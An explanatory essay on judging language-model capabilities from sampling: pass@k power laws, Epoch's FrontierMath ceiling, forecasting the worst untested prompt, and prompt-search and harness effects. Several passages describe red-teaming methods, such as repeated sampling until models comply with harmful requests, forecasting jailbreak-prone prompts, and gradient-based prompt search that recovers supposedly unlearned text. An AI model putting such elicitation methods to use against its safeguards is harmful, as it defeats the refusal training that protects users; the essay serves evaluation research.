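Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a benchmark average follows this power law only if the density has this shape near zero. They checked the theory on the Pythia models' attempts at 128 mathematics problems, and on repeated attempts to get several companies' models to comply with 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, failure became exponentially rarer as attempts increased. The averages mostly followed power laws, and the estimated success probabilities had the expected pile-up near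 zero. Llama 3 8B was the exception. It complied with every harmful request within the sampling budget, so there was no pile-up, and the average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

The exponent b therefore depends on both the model and the set of problems. Adding 50 very hard problems to a benchmark changes the curve even though the model is the same. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers deliberately choose problems of varied difficulty, and partly because researchers prefer to write about striking patterns.

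### A floor looks like a very long tail

Now suppose that a share s of the problems has a p of exactly zero. The average failure rate becomes

s + (1 − s) C Γ(b) k^(−b),

where C and b now describe the remaining problems. However large k becomes, pass@k never rises above 1 − s. A language model's p is seldom exactly zero, but a p of 10^−40 produces the same floor for anyone who will ever run the test, and so does a wrong answer key that no competent solver would match.

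Suppose a model has never solved any of 100 problems, and p, the chance that a single sample succeeds, is either zero on all of them or one in a million on all of them. A tester who draws 1,000 samples per problem, or 100,000 in all, has only about a 10% chance of seeing a success if p is one in a million. With ten million samples per problem, the model would almost certainly solve all 100 problems if p is one in a million, and none if p is zero. The tester's data can therefore fit both cases almost equally well, even though their predictions for the larger sample differ by 100 problems.

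Schaeffer and colleagues propose a better way to extend a curve than drawing a straight line through it on logarithmic axes. With n samples per problem, a tester can't measure any success probability between zero and 1/n, but does know how many problems had no successes. Their method fits a distribution to the success counts on all the problems, so that the right share of problems falls in this unmeasured range. It then calculates pass@k from the fitted distribution. On artificial data with a known exponent, the method's relative error was about a tenth of the straight-line method's, an improvement equivalent to taking 100 to 10,000 times as many samples.

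This reduces the sampling needed if the assumption holds. But the smooth fitted distributions give every unsolved problem a small positive p, so the predicted pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows. A tester could instead assume that some problems have p = 0, match the same number of unsolved problems, and predict that pass@k levels off below 100%.

### Epoch's estimate of a ceiling

The research organisation Epoch AI tried to find such a ceiling for FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems written by experts. The answers are typically large whole numbers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are negligible. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), published that October, covers the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, which exclude the hardest tier. Epoch ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on all of them 32 times, with ten times its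 usual limit on tokens. (A software bug meant that GPT-5 ran at its medium reasoning setting instead of the intended high one.)

| Runs | GPT-5: solved at least once | Gain from doubling, in points | ChatGPT Agent: solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | not run |

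Epoch had started from evidence elsewhere that pass@k grows in proportion to the logarithm of k. That happens when the problems' values of p are spread evenly over the powers of ten, with as many between one in 100 and one in 1,000 as between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Each doubling of the number of runs then adds the same amount to pass@k. For GPT-5 the gains shrank, which suggests that each lower level of p had fewer problems.

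The gain fell by about one percentage point with each doubling. If that pattern continues, the next doubling adds half a point and later ones add nothing, so Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. Other patterns fit about as well. If each gain is 70% of the one before, the remaining gains add up to 3.5 points and the curve levels off at almost exactly 50%. A floor plus a power law with b near 0.5 would produce this shape.

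Epoch also admitted that it couldn't rule out a curve that grows very slowly without limit, such as log(log k). A curve of that kind, matched to the last gain in the table, passes 50% after about 450 runs but reaches 100% only after some 15,000 doublings, when the number of runs has about 4,500 digits. Whether the curve has a ceiling therefore hardly matters, and the practical disagreement is about the next few hundred or few thousand runs.

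To check, Epoch picked ten problems at random from the 125 that no model had ever solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each. It solved none of them. Epoch concluded that 100 more tries at each unsolved problem would not yield a large number of new solutions, and a very large number does look unlikely. But ten problems is a small sample. If GPT-5 could solve about 30 of the 125 with those extra tries, a random ten would still miss all 30 about 5% of the time, and 30 problems are 10% of the benchmark.

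Epoch's footnote contains a more serious difficulty. Suppose that a solution needs ten steps and GPT-5 gets each one right half the time. Its chance of solving the problem in one attempt is then (1/2)^10, or one in 1,024, and it needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Epoch would still count such a problem as within reach, yet GPT-5 would have about an 88% chance of failing 132 attempts in a row. Even if all ten retested problems had been of this kind, the 1,000 extra attempts would have had a 38% chance of producing no success, so the check was too small to show that these problems were out of reach in Epoch's sense.

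Epoch then combined GPT-5's 32 runs with the rest of its data, which consisted of 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web, and 79 runs of other models. Together, the models had solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once. They mostly solved the same ones. GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other model did, while ChatGPT Agent solved 14, probably because some problems depend on obscure results that can be found by searching.

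The final estimate of 70% is a sum of rough allowances. Epoch extended the curves for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which added about seven points on the assumption that their new successes wouldn't overlap. It had no good way to extend the other models' curves, so it assumed that more attempts would yield as many new successes from them as from ChatGPT Agent, which added about six more points. Of the remaining 30%, Epoch allowed 10% for faulty problems. This was a cautious figure, since it had originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath was faulty and in October knew of uncorrected errors in 2%. It concluded that about 20% of the problems were sound but probably too hard for the models available then.

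### What happened in 2026

The best single run on the original Tiers 1–3 rose from 29% in October to 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Reliability, at least, improved, but 50% is still below the 57% of the problems that the older models had solved between them.

The ceiling study didn't include Tier 4, the hardest tier, but Epoch kept a tally of the Tier 4 problems that any model had solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a total of nine out of 48 after two runs of GPT-5 Pro. GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 15 in a single run, including four that no model had solved before, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.4 Pro added one more, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Ten extra runs of the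 ordinary GPT-5.4 added another, and the tally was then 20 out of 48. Later models were therefore solving problems that no earlier run had solved.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions, which is a reason to be cautious about its models' scores. Epoch AI compared GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its results on the problems Epoch holds back. The model did better on Tiers 1–3 where OpenAI had the solutions (52% against 42%) and worse on Tier 4 (25% against 55%). Neither difference was statistically significant.

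Meanwhile, errors were being found in the test itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes faults that Epoch found in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. On one, the grading program had been rejecting right answers, so Epoch had recorded GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 as failing a problem they had solved. The other was misstated, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it after Epoch fixed the wording. By May, a review with AI assistance had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*.

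Epoch AI published a corrected set of FrontierMath problems on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected and five deleted problems in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and seven deleted in Tier 4. Together these make up 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors small but critical, and adds that all models scored higher on the corrected set but ranked much as before. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

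Fable 5 solved 87% of the 285 private problems that remained in Tiers 1–3, or about 248. Models had solved at most 165 of those 248 by October 2025, so Fable 5 solved at least 80 that Epoch had never seen a model solve. It also solved about 45 more than the 203 that Epoch had thought the 2025 models might solve with unlimited runs.

In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% on Tier 4, which is every problem but one. The last one fell soon afterwards, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. (Harder problems remain: GPT-6 Astra settled only 3% of the 68 open conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, put to it.)

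### How many of the unreachable problems were broken?

Epoch's changelog gives the total number of faulty problems, but not how many were among the 125 that no model had solved by October 2025. If errors were equally common among solved and unsolved problems, about 53 of the 125 were faulty. Those alone would be nearly twice the 29 faulty problems Epoch had allowed for in the whole benchmark.

The true number is probably higher than 53, because a wrong answer key or a misstated question usually makes a model fail. The same models also generally scored higher once the problems were fixed. At the extreme, the faulty problems could account for nearly all of the 125. The models of 2025 would then already have solved almost every sound problem in Tiers 1–3, and the "ceiling" would have measured Epoch's error rate. This is unlikely, but the published counts don't rule it out.

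The shape of the curve does not show whether a problem is faulty or the models really cannot solve it. Epoch would have learned more about its ceiling by closely reading a dozen of the unsolved problems and comparing the models' most common answers with the answer key than by running another 1,000 attempts.

### Why Fable 5 doesn't refute a claim about GPT-5

Epoch's claim was about the models available in October 2025, so the 2026 successes of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra can't refute it.

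A later model's success can strengthen the earlier claim that GPT-5 could not solve a problem. GPT-5 may have failed because the problem was unsolvable as written. If a later model solves it in its original wording, that rules out this explanation and makes GPT-5's failures better evidence about its ability. But if the later model solved a corrected version, GPT-5's failures are very weak evidence, because it was never tested on a sound version of the problem.

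Testing the October estimate properly would require rerunning the old models on the corrected problems. If GPT-5, ChatGPT Agent and the others together solved more than 70% of them, the 70% ceiling would be wrong for the corrected benchmark, which is surely the version Epoch's readers cared about. Companies withdraw old models, so a claim like this can become impossible to check within a year or two.

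The 2026 results do refute the broader claim that people tend to hear, that AI can't solve these problems. Epoch never made that claim. Its post mentions a projection from another of its reports that scores would reach 70% in the first half of 2026, and calls it believable. Fable 5 passed 70% in June, with some help from the corrections.

### Predicting the worst prompt from a small test

So far, the problems stayed the same and only the number of samples grew. But a company that releases a model can test only thousands of prompts, while its users will send billions of different ones. One of the untested prompts may work far better than any the company tested.

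*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how well the best untested prompt will work. It defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sample from that prompt shows a given behaviour, which is p for that prompt. A tester draws a few hundred or a thousand prompts at random and measures p for each, even when p is too small for the behaviour to appear in ordinary sampling. If the behaviour is one specific short output, the tester can calculate p from the token probabilities in a single run per prompt.

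The tester then converts each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. For the ten highest scores, the tester plots the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, allows a few possible shapes for the tail of a distribution. Jones and colleagues argue that these scores should follow the one called Gumbel, for which the points lie close to a straight line:

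log(1/n) = c − dψ.

The tester fits c and d, then uses them with a much larger n to predict the score ψ of the best of n prompts. The formula p = e^(−e^(−ψ)) converts that score into the prompt's predicted success probability.

A made-up example shows how fast p can grow for the best prompt. The straight line implies that the logarithm of this p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the best of 100 prompts has a p of one in a million, or 10^−6, and the best of 1,000 has 10^−4.5, about one in 32,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the best of 10,000 should have 10^−3.4, about one in 2,400, and the best of 100,000 about one in 340. A tester who took one sample from each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no successes.

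Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests that the developer had trained them to refuse, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. On average, the forecast was off by a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten). Fitting a bell curve to all the scores, instead of a line to the top ten, gave forecasts that were off by a factor of about 250. The forecasts were better when the tester had more prompts. When 900 prompts were used to predict the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

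For a safety claim, the direction of the error matters more than its size. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. A forecast therefore can't serve as an upper limit on p without a generous margin. Jones and colleagues didn't attach error bars to their forecasts.

The second forecast was how common bad prompts would be, meaning prompts that raise the chance of a telltale word above some threshold, such as 50%. The small set contained no such prompts, so their frequency had to be extrapolated. The method's average error was a factor of six or seven, while the bell curve was wrong by a factor of thousands. The third forecast was the chance of at least one bad output if every prompt is sampled once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This chance can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce a bad output.

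Most of these experiments tracked one exact wording of the output, which gives only a lower limit on the danger. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 samples from each of 10,000 prompts and counted any output that contained a key term. The scores still lay roughly on a line. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time. It also did fairly well on a different kind of behaviour, a model's answers to two-option questions (such as whether to avoid being switched off) under thousands of job descriptions.

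The method assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. People who want to misuse a model change their prompts when they see what fails, so this assumption does not hold in the cases that worry regulators most. Jones and colleagues were also able to check extrapolations only up to a factor of 1,000. They think the method could extend to billions of prompts, but nobody can verify that directly.

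Extrapolation can also miss rare prompts that work for a different reason from the rest, and more careful fitting can't fix this. Suppose that one prompt in 50,000 works this way, as Cammarata's instruction to GPT-3 did when it changed how the model treated nonsense questions. A random set of 1,000 prompts would miss it 98% of the time, and the line fitted to the other prompts' scores would give no sign that it existed. This is the reverse of the hidden floor problem, because the untested part of the distribution holds unexpected successes instead of failures.

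### Measuring a tiny probability without waiting for it

The tester can avoid some of the extrapolation if they can measure small values of p with less compute. Jones and colleagues suggest two ways to do this but tried neither. The simpler one is to stop sampling early from prompts that clearly won't be among the top ten, since only the top ten affect the line.

The other is importance sampling. The tester makes success more common, for instance by adding a hint to the prompt, and then corrects for the help. If P(x) is the probability of an output x under the original prompt and Q(x) is its probability with the hint, then

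p ≈ (1/n) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the successful outputs,

where n is the number of samples drawn with the hint. An output with a probability of one in 10,000 with the hint and one in a billion without it counts as one hundred-thousandth of a success. The tester can compute both probabilities from the model's token probabilities, provided the developer gives access to them.

This works well only if the hint leads to the solutions that the model would find without it. If the model would usually succeed by another route, the hinted samples rarely include that route and the estimate is usually too low. A high estimate is therefore decent evidence against an inability claim, but a low one is only weak evidence for it.

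When a problem has to be solved in steps, a tester can estimate p by measuring the success rate of each step and multiplying the rates, a method statisticians call splitting. In Epoch's example of ten steps with a 50% chance each, 1,000 ordinary samples contain about one success on average and none 38% of the time. Drawing 100 samples for each step instead gives an estimate of p that is typically within about a third of the right value. With 20 steps, p is about one in a million, and 2,000 samples divided among the steps still give a useful estimate, whereas ordinary sampling would need millions.

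To do this, the tester needs a way to grade partial solutions and has to start each step from partial solutions the model itself produced. Starting from a tidy solution written by a person would make the later steps too easy and the estimate of p too high. The product also leaves out any route to the answer that skips the chosen steps.

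## Searching adaptively and separating the model's part from the search's

The limits on p so far apply when testers draw each sample independently. People who badly want a particular output look at what failed and change the next attempt, which makes the series an adaptive search. Cammarata did this by hand when he rewrote Lacker's prompt for GPT-3, and software can do it thousands of times. An adaptive search can reach outputs that independent sampling would practically never produce. But the person or program running it may have supplied part of the answer, so a success is harder to interpret.

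Suppose the answer to a problem is a seven-digit number and the "model" being tested picks digits at random. If the tester only marks each guess right or wrong, 64 different guesses have about a one in 156,000 chance of including the answer. If the tester also reports how many digits are right, a simple program can change one digit at a time, watch the count, and reach the answer in at most 64 guesses, one to start with and up to nine more for each digit. The program finds the answer by using the tester's feedback, and the model is no better at mathematics than before.

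An adaptive search can do better than a fixed list of guesses because its feedback is graded. If every reply before the last is "wrong", the replies can't guide the search, and the tester could have written out all the guesses in advance.

The 3/n rule for failures doesn't apply to adaptive search either. A thousand failures, each with a slightly better prompt than the last, don't put an upper limit on the chance that the next prompt succeeds. The digit-changing program, for example, can fail 63 times in a row and then be certain to succeed on the next try.

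### What a short prompt can force

A prompt can contain the answer outright, as in "Repeat after me: 57", but it can also force an output without containing it in any readable form. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took short passages from Wikipedia and chose a target token to follow each one. They then searched for up to ten tokens that, placed in front of the passage, would make the target the model's most likely next token. For all but the shortest prompts they used greedy coordinate gradient, which uses the model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would make the target more likely, tries some of them and keeps the best. The searcher has to know the target before starting this kind of search.

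| Target token | Share of targets the search could force (Falcon-7b) |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next | 97% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | 89% |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole range, likeliest to least likely | 46% |

In the last group, the unlikely tokens that the search could force did not need longer prompts than the likely ones. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four or fewer tokens added to the prompt.

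Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can complete "The Titanic sank in the year". If the tester searches for a prompt that produces "1912", the search will very probably succeed. But Bhargava and colleagues could force about nine in ten of a model's 75 most likely continuations of a sentence, and most of those continuations are wrong. So finding such a prompt is hardly any evidence that the model has stored the date. A simple control is to search just as hard for a prompt that produces a wrong answer, such as "1913". If that is equally easy to force, then forcing "1912" is no evidence that the model has stored the date.

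These results cover single tokens from three fairly small models. They are lower limits, since a better search might have forced more of the targets. Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper limit for one attention layer, the part of a transformer in which tokens exchange information. The prompt's contribution to the layer's output can't exceed a bound that grows in proportion to the number of prompt tokens. If the fixed text pushes the output further off target than that bound, no prompt of that length can correct it. The proof doesn't extend to a whole model, so the 54% of targets that the search missed may still be reachable.

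### Counting the help in bits

To judge how much of a success the searcher could have supplied, it helps to count doublings of the success probability. One doubling is one bit. The chance of at least one success in k independent tries is never more than k times the chance in one try:

1 − (1 − p)^k ≤ kp.

So k tries add at most log₂ k bits, which is 10 bits for 1,024 tries and about 20 for a million. A blind guess at a seven-digit answer has a one in ten million chance of being right, which is about 23 bits short of certainty.

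The same reasoning covers the choice of a prompt. If a tester picks the best of N prompts, its success probability is at most N times the average over all of them, because it is only one term in the sum. Picking it therefore adds at most log₂ N bits. A tester who may choose any 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 is choosing among 50,000^20 prompts, and

20 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 312 bits.

A freely chosen 20-token prompt can hold more than 13 times the information needed to specify a seven-digit answer. Even two freely chosen tokens, which hold 31 bits, could in principle be enough. So if someone optimizes a 20-token prompt until a model prints the right seven digits, the result is no evidence that the model can solve the problem.

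Feedback also gives the search information, which can be counted in bits. A reply that gives the number of correct digits, from zero to seven, has eight possible values and so provides up to three bits. A score with many decimal places can provide far more.

These figures are upper limits on the help, and the real amount may be zero. "Let's think step by step" could in principle encode an answer, but it obviously doesn't. For a less obvious prompt, testers can show this by reusing it on many problems. A hundred seven-digit answers need about 2,325 bits, and a 20-token prompt has room for only about 13 of those answers. If one such prompt makes a model get all hundred right, it can't have supplied more than about 13 answers, even if the tester chose it knowing all of them. If the tester chose it before seeing the problems, it can't have supplied any.

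### Prompts shorter than the text they produce

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned this kind of accounting into a test. They wanted to know whether a model has memorised a text, for example one under copyright. It isn't enough that some prompt produces the text, because the prompt might include it. They therefore credit the model only if the prompt is shorter than the text. The compression ratio is

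(tokens in the text) / (tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it exactly),

with the model always picking its most likely token. A ratio above one counts as memorised.

To look for the shortest prompt, their program starts with five random tokens and improves them by greedy coordinate gradient. If the text appears, it tries again with one token fewer. If the text hasn't appeared after a set number of steps, it tries again with five more.

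They checked the test on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. The search compressed none of 100 random strings and none of the sentences from Associated Press articles written after the models' training. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it compressed almost half of a set of famous quotations. A long enough prompt can also make the model output the random strings and news sentences, so the test needs the length limit to separate what the model stored from what the searcher put in.

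The test can refute a claim that a model has forgotten something. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on questions and answers about 200 fictional authors and then trained it to unlearn some of them. After 16 steps the model couldn't reproduce any of the unlearned answers when asked, but a considerable share of them were still compressible. They also examined a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Adversarial prompts elicited 57% of the right answers from the original model and 50% from the version trained to forget. Those prompts contained no information about the answers, so they supplied zero bits by the accounting above, and the claim that the model had forgotten the books was mostly false.

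A failure to compress is weaker evidence, since the search may have missed a shorter prompt. The test is also of little use for short answers, because a single token can't be compressed and a number of two or three tokens leaves almost no room for a prompt. A model can produce some texts from a short prompt without having memorised them, and Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of "count from 1 to 1000". Such cases complicate their measurement of memorisation, but they are good evidence that a model can count, because the prompt is far too short to contain the output.

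### GPT-4o and the coloured grids

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every task follows a different rule, so that nobody can prepare for it. Language models did badly on these puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs competitions on them, reported in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that GPT-4o solved 9% of the public evaluation tasks and 5% of a semi-private set when asked for the answers directly.

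Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write Python programs instead. His software ran each program on the example pairs, kept the programs that reproduced all of them, and submitted their outputs for the new grid. ARC Prize reports that this solved 43% of the tasks with 2,048 programs per task. This selection doesn't require knowing the answer, because the example pairs are part of the question.

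Greenblatt's *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) describes a larger run on 100 public evaluation tasks, with three guesses per task instead of the two that the current rules allow.

| Method | Programs per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best version of the prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best version of the prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| All four versions combined | 5,120 | 37% |
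| All four versions, then revision | about 8,160 | 50% |

The last row shows the adaptive step. Greenblatt's software took the 12 most promising programs for each task, showed GPT-4o their outputs alongside the correct ones, and asked for about 3,000 corrected versions. Each doubling of the independent samples had added three percentage points. Extrapolating from the first 5,120 programs would therefore have predicted a gain of about two points from another 3,000, but the revisions added 13.

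Greenblatt estimates that reaching 50% without revision would have taken 100,000 programs per task with his best prompt and 1.5 million with his first. By these estimates, which extrapolate a fitted line well beyond the data, revision reduced the number of programs needed by a factor of about 12 and better prompting reduced it by a factor of 15, or a little under four bits each.

Greenblatt did the prompting himself and spent six days and about $40,000 on the project. His prompts were about 30,000 tokens long and included worked examples he wrote by hand and text descriptions of the grids to compensate for GPT-4o's weak vision. One commenter under *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* argued that the real finding was that a human who knows the style of the puzzles can devise a method and use GPT-4o for some of the work. Greenblatt replied that he and GPT-4o each deserved some of the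 credit, and that the method wouldn't work at all without a model about as good as GPT-4o.

Greenblatt tuned his method on the training tasks and a separate group of 100 evaluation tasks, and took his results from tasks he hadn't used. This separation matters because a 30,000-token prompt could hold the answers to many puzzles. The method solved about the same share of ARC Prize's semi-private tasks (43%) as of its public ones (42%). His prompts taught GPT-4o a way of working, but they can't have contained the solutions to these tasks. The claim that GPT-4o can't solve more than a tenth of these puzzles is therefore true if E allows only direct questions, and false if E allows an expert's general prompt and a few thousand programs.

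#### Would trial and error have done as well?

ARC Prize replied that brute force, without AI, can solve at least half of the tasks. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence from a 2020 competition. Most entries were programs that try combinations of ready-made grid operations, such as reflecting a shape or filling it in. All the entries together solved 49% of the private tasks, with fairly little computation. The best single program of this kind has since reached 40%.

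Greenblatt had already written that choosing the best of 6,000 random Python programs would not work, and in replies on Redwood Research's blog he called his method "very, very far off actual brute force". He is surely right about random Python, but that isn't what the 2020 programs searched. If a programmer writes a language of 100 useful grid operations, it has 100 million four-step programs. A fast computer can work through all of them, but a random sample of 2,048 would have only about a 0.002% chance of including any particular one. This kind of brute force needs vastly more candidates than GPT-4o did, and it also needs the programmer's knowledge of which operations are useful.

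Chollet and colleagues say that the two approaches score in the 40% range with comparable computing budgets. Assembling a program from ready-made operations costs far less than generating one with GPT-4o, so the same budget presumably produces many more assembled programs. Whether GPT-4o's success is impressive therefore depends on whether B, the budget in the claim, is measured in candidates or dollars. Chollet and colleagues conclude that a score can only be assigned to an approach together with its compute budget. They estimate that a method like Greenblatt's could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per task.

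ARC Prize's reply is a good objection to treating 43% as proof of general reasoning, since a program with no general reasoning does about as well. It doesn't show that GPT-4o contributed nothing, because two methods can get similar scores in different ways. It would be useful to know how many of the tasks GPT-4o solved can't be solved by brute force.

Another check is to give a similar search to weaker models. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, drew 3,000 independent programs per task from each of several open models and then 3,000 revisions. The search raised their scores from 1–2% to between 14% and 26%. With slightly more programs and two guesses per task, Greenblatt's method scored 48%. The prompts and the tasks differed somewhat, but the gap suggests that the search supplies a large improvement for any model and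 that much of the rest depended on GPT-4o. (Pourcel and colleagues got their best model to 52% by retraining it on its own attempts, which a claim about the original model may or may not allow.)

One sceptical reader of Greenblatt's post said he would change his mind if a model needed fewer than 500 programs. Six months later, Jeremy Berman had raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the semi-private tasks from 14% to 53.6% with at most 500 programs per task, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). He did this by repeatedly asking the model for variations on the best programs so far. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that, in the same month, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. Each sample in the smaller run averaged about 56,000 tokens, and Chollet guessed that o3 was searching through possible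 solutions within its own chain of thought. If so, a tester can credit the model with that search. However, OpenAI had trained this version on most of the public training tasks, so some of the gain may come from practice.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, ARC Prize reported two scores for the new model on the semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

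The difference is in the harness, ARC Prize's word for the scaffold that connects a model to the games. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations instead of cutting them off. With this harness, Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning switched off and up to 99.9% at other levels of reasoning effort. With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

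The lower score supports comparisons between models, because they all face the same conditions. It also shows how well Astra does when it has to rely on its own notes. But it doesn't establish a limit on what Astra can do in these games, and the 99.9% score disproves such a limit for any E that includes OpenAI's memory features. Those features contain nothing about the games and give the model back its own earlier reasoning, so in the accounting above they supply no part of the solution. ARC Prize doesn't take either score as proof of human-level general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

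OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games under the official harness, which threw away its reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. It scored 38.3% when its reasoning was kept and the record was condensed.

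Many reports nevertheless compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. But TNW's headline overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same memory features in OpenAI's July test and scored 38.3%, though on different games, so the harness can't be the whole reason for Astra's 99.9%.

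### How much of AlphaEvolve is the model?

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, searches for better solutions to mathematical problems, such as how to pack circles into a square. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model writes programs, an evaluator runs and scores each one, and the system puts some of the better-scoring programs into the prompt for the next round. AlphaEvolve has improved on several published records, which refutes the claim that no system built around a language model can do so. It is less clear how much the language model contributed to these results.

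Researchers can find out what the evolutionary search adds by keeping the model and removing the search. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) did this on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. AlphaEvolve isn't public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system. They compared it with independent sampling from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and with a sequential method that shows the model a random selection of its earlier working programs without favouring the good ones. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and the same plain prompt. The table shows results for four of the nine problems, and higher is better for all four.

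| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the sequential method did so on six. ShinkaEvolve's elaborate procedure for choosing which programs to breed from seems to add little on most of these problems. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and ShinkaEvolve sometimes used cheaper Gemini models. None of the $20 methods came close to AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance,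 and we can't tell from the table which of these made the difference.

Other tests give mixed results on how much the search machinery matters. *CodeEvolve* (2025) used a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. With 26 circles, a basic evolutionary search needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system, and with 32 circles only the full system beat AlphaEvolve. A factor of two is only about one bit, but the 32-circle result is stronger evidence that the machinery matters. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), by contrast, the best program from every variant of the search scored between 0.857 and 0.877 on a held-out benchmark.

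To measure what the model adds, a researcher has to run a separate test that keeps the search but replaces the model with a weaker one or with random changes to the programs. The replacement should get the same computing time, because AlphaEvolve's model often writes programs that are themselves searches, and the evaluator spends many hours running them. Ordinary optimization software is the nearest thing to such a control. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) notes that other researchers used commercial solvers to get state-of-the-art results on several packing problems of this kind. ImprovEvolve's own system, which uses a language model, matched or exceeded those results after light adjustments by hand. A record on one of these problems is therefore weak evidence that the solution required a language model.

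Testers should log what humans contribute to the search, including hints in the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing gives the best known result, suggests larger circles in the middle, and names the optimization routines to use. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt, and it matched its published result every time. With a plain prompt, it did so in one of three runs. If the prompts made no difference, four successes in six runs would still split this way one time in five. Letting the system look up research can also help. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), an evolutionary search on circle packing reached 2.735 using only the model's own knowledge and 2.981 when the system could also look up research.

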